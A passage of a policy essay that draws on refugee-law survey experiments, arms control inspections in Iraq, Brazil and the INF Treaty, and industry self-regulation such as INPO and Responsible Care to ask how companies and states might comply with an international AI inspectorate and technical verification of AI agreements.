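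In Turkey, the same kind of argument backfired. Cope and Crabtree's *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (2020) reports on face-to-face interviews with 1,335 Turkish citizens in September 2017, when the country had already taken in more than 3 million refugees. Interviewers asked them to suppose that the government had decided to turn away all new arrivals from Syria. One group heard nothing more. Others heard that international law obliged Turkey to accept the refugees, that it did not, that many other countries were accepting refugees, or that Turkey and many other countries had promised to accept them. Both legal statements were defensible, because Turkey had ratified the relevant agreement with a reservation whose validity lawyers dispute.

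The statement about the legal obligation raised support for closing the border from about 4.0 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, although Cope and Crabtree had predicted that it would reduce support. The increase is about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though some 81 percent of all respondents already backed the policy, which left little room for support to grow. The other three statements had no significant effect.

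The backlash came mostly from voters for the AKP, President Erdoğan's nationalist party. The legal statement raised their support for closing the border by 0.44 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 points among everyone else. The backlash also appeared stronger among less educated people. Cope and Crabtree looked for these patterns only after seeing the main result, and the difference between AKP voters and others is significant only at the 10 percent level. They attribute the backlash to many nationalist Turks seeing international institutions as Western bodies making demands on their country.

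Turkey is not the only exception. In an earlier experiment by Yonatan Lupu and Geoffrey Wallace, described by Cope and Crabtree, Indians became less willing to support a policy when told that it violated international law, while Israelis became more willing. In another experiment, respondents at a Pakistani university supported a policy on women more when they heard that a UN agency backed it. About three quarters of them had graduate degrees, so they may resemble AI engineers in education more than the Turkish sample does.

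Several things could explain why the results differ. Under the group-value account, people respond well to an authority only if they identify with the community it represents, which fits the nationalist voters in Turkey. The subject matters too, because refugee law asks citizens to bear costs for foreigners, whereas many of the American experiments concerned human rights or the conduct of war. The wording may also have played a part, since "obligated under international law" sounds like an order from outside, while a promise sounds like the country's own decision. The two statements had significantly different effects in Turkey, but the promise did not increase support either, so presenting an AI limit as a national promise might avoid a backlash without increasing acceptance.

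None of these experiments compares an international obligation with a domestic one. A Turkish voter who objected to international law might have objected just as much to a ruling from a Turkish court. Pinto, Rickard and Vreeland (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of an obligation's source in *How the IMF Influences Public Opinion towards Policy Reform*. They described a government's spending cuts to 3,649 people in Argentina, Mexico and Spain, and told some of them that the IMF had required the cuts. They varied the size of the cuts and the services affected separately, so people could not infer from the IMF's involvement that the cuts were harsher.

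Mentioning the IMF did not increase opposition in any of the three countries. On a seven-point scale, opposition was 0.09 points lower when the IMF had required the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.05 points. Argentina has a long and bitter history with the IMF, but its result was similar to Mexico's, so a bad history with an international body does not by itself produce a backlash.

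Pinto and colleagues added four results from an earlier study in Ireland, Greece, Portugal and Spain, and found that the IMF's involvement slightly reduced opposition overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. People in that study also heard that the country would lose an emergency loan without the cuts, which gave them a reason to accept the cuts whether or not they thought the IMF had a right to demand them. Pinto and colleagues think that the IMF's involvement may also persuade people that cuts are necessary and not just politically convenient. An international AI body might similarly gain acceptance for a limit by convincing people that the danger is real.

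### Business leaders and other elites

Executives of AI companies have more influence over policy than most voters, and more contact with international institutions. In 2021 Soetkin Verhaegen, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published an analysis of a survey of 860 members of the elite in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, including business leaders, politicians, officials, journalists, researchers and civil society leaders. Respondents' views of an international organisation's legitimacy depended most consistently on whether they found it democratic, effective and fair, rather than on what they expected to gain from it or how attached they felt to the wider world.

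A 2022 article by the same three researchers and Lisa Dellmuth found that elites in five of these countries considered international organisations more legitimate than the general public did. Differences in social and economic position, political values, identification with the country or the world, and trust in domestic institutions helped to explain the gap. The role of domestic trust fits Walters's suspicion that questions about legitimacy partly measure a general attitude towards authority.

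These surveys suggest that experiments on the public may exaggerate how much an AI executive would object to an international overseer. They are weaker evidence of how she would act. The surveys measured legitimacy by asking about confidence, which may reflect only a belief that an organisation is competent, and the answers are open to shared-method bias. They also had only about 140 respondents per country across all six sectors, far too few to analyse technology companies separately. And approving of the World Health Organization has no consequences for a chief executive, whereas an AI inspectorate could delay her products.

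### From a treaty to a laboratory

Suppose several governments agree that developers must report every failed safety test. Many people have to act on that agreement before an engineer fills in a report.

| Step | Who decides | How a practitioner's view of the international body could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments | Companies lobby their government to sign, refuse or weaken the text |
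| National law | Legislators | Companies press for a faithful version or a minimal one |
| Regulator | National officials | Very little, because companies deal with the national agency |
| Firm | Directors and lawyers | They read an unclear rule generously or look for a way round it |
| Engineer | Whoever runs the test | She reports a borderline failure or calls it a glitch, if she knows where the rule comes from |

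Practitioners' opinions probably have the most influence early on, when they can stop a rule from being adopted. A government that listens to its companies will tend to sign agreements they already find tolerable. Because of this selection, compliance would look good even if nobody felt any duty to the international body.

Once an international rule is national law, a company that dislikes the international body may still obey because it respects its own parliament or fears its own regulator. The English skippers were in a similar position with their EU fishing quotas. An engineer may know the rule only as a line in her employer's handbook, in which case her opinion of the treaty cannot affect what she does.

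A rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the body that made it. Take some invented numbers. Say there is a 90 percent chance that the national law matches the treaty, an 80 percent chance that the regulator has the staff to apply it, an 80 percent chance that the firm then adopts the right procedure, and a 90 percent chance that the engineer follows it. The chance that a given failure gets reported is

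0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52.

If respect for the treaty made every engineer follow the procedure, this would rise only to 0.58. If better staffing raised the regulator's figure from 80 to 95 percent, it would rise to 0.62. In practice, the steps depend on one another. For example, an engineer who believes in the rule might report a failure even if her employer had no procedure. Still, the EU record suggests that administrative capacity deserves at least as much attention as legitimacy.

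Some international rules pass through fewer steps. Börzel notes that EU rules take effect without ratification by each member state, and an EU regulation applies to companies directly. A company then knows whose rule it is following, so its opinion of the EU is more likely to affect whether it accepts the rule.

Politicians can also publicize a rule's international origin when it isn't apparent from the law. A national statute on AI testing might attract little attention until an opponent calls it a foreign order, and some people may then react as the nationalist voters in Turkey did. Nobody appears to have tested this on engineers. An experiment could give engineers the same national statute and tell only half of them that it implements an international agreement.

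## Case histories of arms control inspection

Under arms control treaties, foreign officials inspect factories, laboratories and military bases, much as an international AI inspectorate would. In most of the cases below, costs or threats changed at the same time as the inspectors.

### Iraq under two inspectorates

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time. Governments lent and paid almost all of its staff and supplied most of its equipment.

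*Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes a strong perception that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, influenced UNSCOM's inspectors. Iraq accused the inspectors of gathering intelligence and for a time banned the Americans among them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. UNSCOM had left Iraq a few weeks earlier, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

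The spying made Iraq's complaint credible, but it can't explain why Iraq began obstructing the inspectors. Iraq was already hiding weapons programmes in 1991, when UNSCOM had barely started work and had the full support of the Security Council.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). In describing the change, UNMOVIC (2002) emphasises that its staff were UN employees. A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for its work. It bought most of its own equipment, recruited inspectors from more than 50 countries, and gave them several weeks of training that covered national sensitivities as well as weapons.

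In June 2000 the former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, described efforts to resume inspections as still at an impasse. Iraq kept the new inspectors, UNMOVIC, out until the United States was threatening to invade. This delay suggests that UNSCOM's lack of independence was not the main obstacle, since Iraq should otherwise have admitted UNMOVIC fairly soon.

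| Period | Who employed the inspectors | Military pressure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | Mostly their own governments | Occasional air strikes | Partial and often disputed |
| 2000 to mid-2002 | The UN | Air patrols, but no invasion force | None |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | The UN | An invasion force gathering nearby | Prompt access to almost every site |

Iraq's access policy changed in 2002, when the threat grew but the inspectors' employer stayed the same. This suggests that the threat mattered more than the redesign. However, the resolution that created UNMOVIC also changed the terms. Iraq would get only a suspension of sanctions if it cooperated, and it apparently hoped that sanctions would erode anyway. Three permanent members of the Council, France, Russia and China, also abstained on the resolution, as the Washington Institute notes. Iraq may therefore have rejected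 a poor bargain without caring much who employed the inspectors.

Iraq's behaviour after inspections resumed also fits deterrence better than new respect for the inspectors. In January 2003 Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating fairly well on access but had not genuinely accepted disarmament. Over the following weeks, as more troops arrived, Iraq allowed surveillance flights and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Saddam Hussein still accused the inspectors of spying. The redesign may have made this accusation less persuasive to others, since UNMOVIC reports that its varied staff made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

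UNMOVIC considers complete independence a prerequisite for a UN inspection agency, but it also describes military, political and economic pressure as crucial to the inspectors' achievements. Its staff had an obvious interest in judging inspections favourably, but outside observers also judged them favourably. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg's *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (2004) calls the UN's measures in Iraq a "remarkable success".

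After the invasion of Iraq, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had met much of the requirement to disarm while obstructing the inspectors, but it could not prove this because it had also destroyed the evidence. An AI company that deleted a dangerous model without keeping records would have the same problem.

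Iraq's missile work shows the effect of inspectors more directly. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq tried to hide some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once a full monitoring system was running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Iraq complained of bias throughout the years it held back, so the chance of detection seems to have restrained it even though it rejected the overseer. However, Iraq also had more oil money to spend on missiles after 1999, which may also help explain why the work resumed.

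Making inspectors more independent of governments made it harder to get expert staff. In UNSCOM's early years, governments lent it some of their best specialists, and very few people anywhere had hands-on experience of making biological weapons. An AI inspectorate would have similar trouble finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies it would inspect.

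### Nuclear plants under regional and global inspectors

Some countries have accepted inspectors from their own region more readily than inspectors from a global body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. ABACC (2025) lists two similar regional systems, one run by the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the other by ABACC, the joint nuclear inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina.

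Euratom was already inspecting nuclear plants in Western Europe when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed it but put off ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed how to divide the work. Under the agreement they reached in 1973, Euratom kept its own inspection system, and the IAEA verified Euratom's findings, partly by observing its inspections. The five countries joined the treaty in 1975.

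These governments may have considered Euratom the more legitimate overseer because they had helped create it and helped run it. They also had commercial reasons to resist the IAEA. Two sets of inspectors would take up more of plant operators' time than one, and West German companies feared that IAEA inspectors from competing countries would learn their industrial secrets. Their American and British competitors would not face this risk, because the treaty did not require states with nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

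In December 1967 the American and British governments offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA. The offer made the system fairer without changing the inspectors, but it also reduced the Germans' competitive disadvantage. The outcome therefore does not show whether fairness or competition mattered more to them.

### Brazil, Argentina and the centrifuges at Resende

Brazil and Argentina both ran secret nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they created ABACC to check that all their nuclear activities were peaceful. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, which ABACC says keeps the results impartial.

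ABACC gained access to military sites that the IAEA could not yet enter. In *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope*, Togzhan Kassenova quotes Carlos Feu Alvim, a former ABACC secretary, who recalls that the discussion with the Brazilian navy was "not an easy" one but produced an acceptable inspection method. The IAEA later accepted the same method after a long negotiation.

This comes close to a source effect, since different overseers sought access to the same sites and used the same method. But the delay before the IAEA gained access makes Brazil's preference for ABACC look stronger than it was. Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, only five months after they created ABACC, and the agreement took effect in 1994. ABACC could also give each country a look inside the other's plants, which the IAEA could not. A navy that resented all inspectors might still have accepted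 Argentine ones in exchange for information about Argentina.

Brazil's best-known dispute with the IAEA began in early 2004 at Resende, where it was building a plant to enrich uranium for power stations. The plant uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Brazil admitted IAEA inspectors but hid the centrifuges behind panels. Morrison writes in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that Brazil had previously covered centrifuges at a small pilot plant without consequences. At a commercial plant, however, someone could divert enough uranium for a weapon and the loss might go unnoticed.

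The two sides reached a compromise in November 2004. Its terms are confidential, but Morrison reports that Brazil agreed to smaller panels and closer monitoring where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, add that Brazil apparently had to redesign the casings for later parts of the plant. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

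Brazil said it was protecting a novel centrifuge whose rotors float on magnetic bearings. It claimed the design was 25 percent more efficient than existing centrifuges. Kassenova cites Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, who objected that a centrifuge's casing normally hides its sensitive parts and that, as far as he knew, inspectors had never leaked such information. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggests instead that Brazil was hiding centrifuges copied from a European design. Brazil denied having foreign help with the technology.

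Under either explanation, Brazil objected to what the inspectors might see. Its disarmament ambassador, Sérgio de Queiroz Duarte, treated the dispute as an ordinary negotiation over how to inspect a new facility, and the IAEA resolved it by changing how it inspected the plant. EU governments' disputes with the European Commission usually take a similar form. The plant has since been used to train inspectors, including six from ABACC and six from the IAEA who took a joint course held partly there in December 2025 (ABACC, 2025).

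Brazil's refusal to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol has more to do with legitimacy. The IAEA developed the protocol after it failed to detect secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea in time. It gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at two hours' notice, to look for activities a country has not declared. Brazil argues that it is unfair to demand more of countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep theirs. President Lula had earlier complained that the NPT asked him to disarm and keep a slingshot while the other side came at him with a cannon.

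Brazil also has practical reasons, which Kassenova lists: worries about industrial espionage, a belief that ABACC's checks are enough, and the navy's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, whose location it would not want to reveal. Such submarines complicate safeguards in general. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the programmes of Brazil, Australia and South Korea will exploit weaknesses in the existing system.

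Two facts suggest that principle is not the main reason. The strongest opposition inside the Brazilian government came from the Defence Ministry, which had the submarine to protect, while views in the Foreign Ministry were more flexible. Brazil also backed an exemption that let India trade in civilian nuclear technology despite having nuclear weapons and staying outside the NPT. Kassenova concludes that Brazil puts its national interests ahead of its principles when the two conflict.

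The submarine is only part of the explanation. Costa, who studied Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, finds that both countries rejected the Additional Protocol despite having different aims. Brazil had come to seek technological autonomy and status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets. Loyalty to their joint agency may have played a part, since Alvim and other Brazilian experts feared that the protocol would in practice replace it. If regional AI inspectorates developed first, their staff and supporters might resist a global one for the same reason.

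### Chemical companies and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention both proposed to send international inspectors into private companies. Much of the chemical industry supported inspection, while the American drug industry opposed routine visits. The proposed inspectorates were similar kinds of overseer, so companies' general views of international bodies cannot easily explain the difference.

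| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological weapons protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trial inspections | Many governments held them at working chemical plants from the late 1980s | Some governments held practice visits, but American companies took little part |
| Protection of secrets | Companies could shield sensitive equipment and papers if they offered another way to show compliance | The draft included similar protections, but drug companies doubted they would work |
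| Early consultation | Industry experts worked with negotiators for years before the text was final | American drug companies had less influence on the design and mostly argued against routine visits |
| Outcome | In force since 1997 | The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed |

In a trial inspection, a government sends a mock team to a real plant, the managers try to prove, without revealing their recipes, that they make no weapons, and both sides report what went wrong. The United States held its first in February 1989 at a chemical plant in West Virginia. Negotiators learned from such exercises which records inspectors needed to see and which they didn't. Companies also got a chance to influence the method. In the Australian nursing homes, a similar sense of influence predicted improvement.

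In 1994 Russian officials visited sites belonging to the American drug manufacturer Pfizer, under an arrangement meant to settle suspicions about both countries' biological programmes. Pfizer had no weapons programme, but it had to admit officials from a former adversary that had run an enormous secret one. The visits probably did little to persuade the American drug industry that a permanent inspectorate would be fair or discreet.

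Chemical companies had money at stake in the convention, so their early involvement may not be the only reason they supported it. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the American chemical manufacturers' association estimated that its members could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not ratify. The industry also wanted to repair its reputation after Western companies helped Iraq and Libya make chemical weapons. Drug companies would have gained much less from the biological protocol.

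Biological inspections also put trade secrets at greater risk than chemical ones. A stolen sample from a chemical plant reveals a product, but a few cells from a drug company's fermenter could let a competitor grow the organism itself. They are harder to limit, too, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a dangerous quantity can fit in a small container. UNMOVIC reports that its predecessor's biological inspectors in Iraq had to replace simple checks of declarations with something closer to a forensic investigation. That change was partly a response to Iraqi deception, but it shows how intrusive a biological inspection can become when inspectors do not believe what they are told.

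Consultation may have resulted from support as well as caused it. A company that already favours a treaty is more likely to offer its plant for a rehearsal, so the selection problem applies here too. The US government, as well as the drug industry, helped defeat the protocol. It said that the draft would fail to catch cheats and would endanger both its defence research and companies' confidential information.

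AI resembles biology more than bulk chemistry in these respects. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are valuable, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model. Developers also use the same computers for harmless and dangerous work. If the chemical precedent is any guide, governments should rehearse inspections at AI companies before they settle the text of an agreement, while the companies' objections can still change the method.

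### Rivals who inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, without a neutral overseer, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They had agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction, and made short-notice visits to bases and former production sites. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

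By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Soviet leaders had for decades condemned inspection on their territory as a cover for spying, so their cooperation was a large change. It began when Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, before any American inspector had a chance to earn Soviet respect.

The United States moved in the opposite direction. It had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but retreated in 1987 once the Soviet Union showed it might agree. American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then enter sensitive sites in the United States, including private defence contractors' plants. Governments evidently judge an inspection rule partly by whether they expect to be the inspector or the host.

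Neither government thought the other had a general right to give it orders. They complied because each could retaliate, each gained access in return, and both wanted to be rid of the missiles. The rule was also easy to check, because under a total ban a single missile proves a violation. A joint commission handled disputes, but it had no neutral chair who could impose a decision.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in 2019. The timing fits the pattern in Iraq, where banned missile work resumed without inspectors. But relations between the United States and Russia had also deteriorated, and monitoring by satellite and other intelligence continued after the inspectors left.

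Mutual inspection could suit an AI agreement between two rival governments that each want to examine the other's laboratories. It is less useful between a government and a company. OpenAI cannot demand to inspect an agency's files in return for opening its own, so the agency needs another way to secure cooperation, such as perceived legitimacy or a credible penalty.

### Proposals to verify an AI agreement

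Several researchers have asked whether technology could do much of an AI inspector's work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, examines possible agreements between states. It mostly assumes that the states would try to cheat, and still concludes that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology, though some would need substantial preparation.

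*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for computing centres with thousands of advanced AI chips. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, and that the system would need protection against abuse.

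One approach would work roughly as follows.

1. A monitoring device records a fingerprint of the data that passes between the chips. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The developer declares what it was doing, such as running a model that has passed its safety tests.
3. The verifier chooses part of the record at random.
4. The developer repeats that part of the work on a secure computer that both sides have checked.
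5. If the result matches the fingerprint, the declaration passes. Only the answer "match" or "no match" leaves the building.

Technical verification would address the fear that divided Brazil and the IAEA at Resende, because the inspector would never see the design. In the simple model of a firm's choice, it would lower the cost of compliance, c, by protecting secrets, and raise the chance of detection, p. A company that felt no duty to obey might then comply, so on this argument the inspector's legitimacy matters much less.

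*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more cautious assessment of what the technology can withstand. It rates twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI models while they are in use. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But this readiness holds only if the organisation running the model cooperates, and none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state might falsify its hardware's reports or lie about which model it was running. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

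### Who certifies the equipment?

A monitoring device that one side builds alone will worry the other. The inspected party needs to know that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspecting party needs to know that nobody has rigged it to report compliance.

The INF Treaty let the host country examine the equipment that inspectors brought in, to make sure that it could not be used for spying. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to check that canisters leaving the factory did not contain a banned missile similar to a permitted one. This reduced their need to trust Soviet declarations. But in March 1990 the Soviet side objected to how the scanner worked and moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments settled the dispute by negotiation.

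Random selection can reduce the need for a trusted certifier. Suppose that one government supplies ten identical devices. The other picks one at random to use and three more at random to take apart. The supplier gains only if the device in use is rigged and the three under examination are not. If it rigs r of the ten, its chance of success is

(r/10) × C(10 − r, 3)/C(9, 3),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three devices from n. The supplier's best choice is to rig two, which succeeds about 13 percent of the time. In that case there is a 53 percent chance that the examiners will take apart at least one rigged device. Neither side has to believe that the other is honest, and no neutral body has to choose the devices.

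The calculation assumes that experts will recognise a rigged device when they take it apart. That is reasonable for a simple detector but much less so for an advanced chip with billions of transistors, where a small change to the circuit could be almost impossible to find. If all ten devices share a flaw that the examiners miss, random selection gives no protection. A government without its own chip experts would also have to rely on someone else's examination.

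Ansari notes that states could together establish certification authorities that no single country could build. Such an authority would have a staffing problem like UNSCOM's, because the few people able to certify an AI chip tend to work for the companies that design or make chips, or for the governments of a few countries. A developer might distrust a chip approved by a competitor's engineers, as Iraq distrusted inspectors on loan from Washington, and would have a similar incentive to exaggerate its suspicions.

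Technical verification therefore moves much of the need for trust from the visiting inspector to the people who design, manufacture and certify the equipment. This can still be an improvement, because experts from rival countries can examine a device for months before anyone installs it, whereas a company has to decide quickly whether to admit an inspector. A fixed device also cannot move on to inspect a neighbouring room, provided nobody can secretly update its software.

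The human layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme depend more directly on legitimacy. Monitoring devices cannot cover an undeclared computing centre, so an engineer may be the only person able to report it. She will be more likely to speak to a body she thinks has a right to know, especially if her employer or government would call her a traitor for it.

The IAEA and Brazil could agree on where to place monitoring equipment at the Resende enrichment plant without agreeing on whether the nuclear order was fair. Brazil continued to object to that order, and it still had no Additional Protocol when the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor compiled its profile of the country. Someone must also decide what counts as a violation and what to do when the equipment detects one.

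## Oversight run or paid for by industry

Companies under an industry overseer usually have a say in what counts as a violation and how violators are treated. This may make them more willing to follow its rules, especially if the inspectors come from their own trade. They may also welcome the overseer because it requires little of them. Companies might join for either reason, so their conduct after joining is better evidence than the fact that they joined.

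### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Chief executives of member companies hold most of its board seats, and members' dues fund most of its annual budget of about $110 million.

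INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Full reviews have traditionally used 18 to 25 experts, some from other companies' plants. They watch operators respond to simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting.

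The members' collective insurer sees INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what a company pays for insurance. If a company leaves a serious problem unsolved, INPO's head takes it up with the chief executive and then, if necessary, with the directors. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. If it discovers an unreported breach of federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

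According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain their problems and plans to their peers. One executive described INPO's hold over him by saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation. As the title suggests, a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear companies, so each has a selfish reason to want the others inspected. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that Rees also pointed to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them, and the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

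INPO's findings were not enough to make the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, reverse its declining performance. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, recounts that INPO concluded in December 1985 that the owner's performance was still declining. Fifteen months later, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of misconduct by its operators.

INPO reports that American plants now perform at close to record levels. But no plants operate outside INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The plants' performance could also be explained by the NRC's tighter oversight after Three Mile Island, or by the extra money owners earn when a plant runs without interruption. INPO and the NRC also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid almost to its thin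 inner lining.

Even if INPO deserves much of the credit, its legitimacy may not be the reason. In the simple model of a firm's choice, inspectors who run similar plants raise the chance of detection, p, while insurance costs and embarrassment raise the penalty, F. Executives may also feel a duty to their peers, L, but its effect can't be separated from those of p and F in INPO's record.

In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that the chief executives on INPO's board expect it to be demanding. That is plausible when each of them fears an accident at another's plant. AI companies might have a similar fear, since a disaster caused by one model could bring strict laws for all of them. But they compete much more directly than electricity companies do. INPO has already had to draw up confidentiality agreements with some developers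 of new reactors, who want to protect their designs from competitors.

### Chemical companies without inspectors

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

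In 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified the Responsible Care programme, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which told companies to reduce waste, for example, but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. At the time of King and Lenox's study, no outsider had to check these reports, and the association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

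King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then predicted each factory's emissions from its size:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where s is the number of employees. They estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each type of product and each year. A factory that emitted more than E* was dirty for its size and line of business. King and Lenox averaged these differences over each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how much the company improved from one year to the next.

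Members of Responsible Care cut emissions no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they cut them more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That check depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. The results are good evidence that Responsible Care did not greatly reduce its members' emissions, but weak evidence that it did harm.

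The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone who looked only at the members could easily have thought the programme a success. King and Lenox also found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

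Responsible Care's members were larger, better known and more polluting than non-members of similar kinds. King and Lenox think that some joined because membership made a polluter harder to tell apart from a clean company. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier in comparison with non-members. The study covers only emissions, so Responsible Care could have prevented accidents or made transport safer without affecting the result.

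| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Chief executives of nuclear companies | Executives of chemical companies |
| Who checks | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Each company checks itself |
| What poor performers risk | Questions from peers, dearer insurance, attention from the NRC | Gentle pressure and offers of help |
| Evidence on results | Better performance, with no comparison group | No faster improvement than non-members |

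The nuclear and chemical industries both set their own rules and feared for their collective reputation, so industry control alone does not explain why INPO seems to have worked better. Inspection and the threat of punishment are obvious possible explanations. Size and competition may also have mattered, since the chemical association had about 180 members, against 22 for INPO today, and its members competed with one another. Antitrust law limits the penalties that companies can jointly impose on a competitor, and an AI industry body could run into the same limits.

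The chemical industry later accepted more checking. By October 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation of members and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

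### Auditors lose the right to review each other

Until 2002, American accounting firms that audited public companies reviewed one another's work. A 2010 speech, the PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, describes the results as poor. Auditors wrote their own standards with little thought for investors, and between 1997 and 2002 more than 800 companies, about one in ten, had to correct their published accounts because of irregularities.

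After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and punishes violations. It is a non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints its members. Public companies and brokers fund it through fees, so audit firms cannot threaten its budget.

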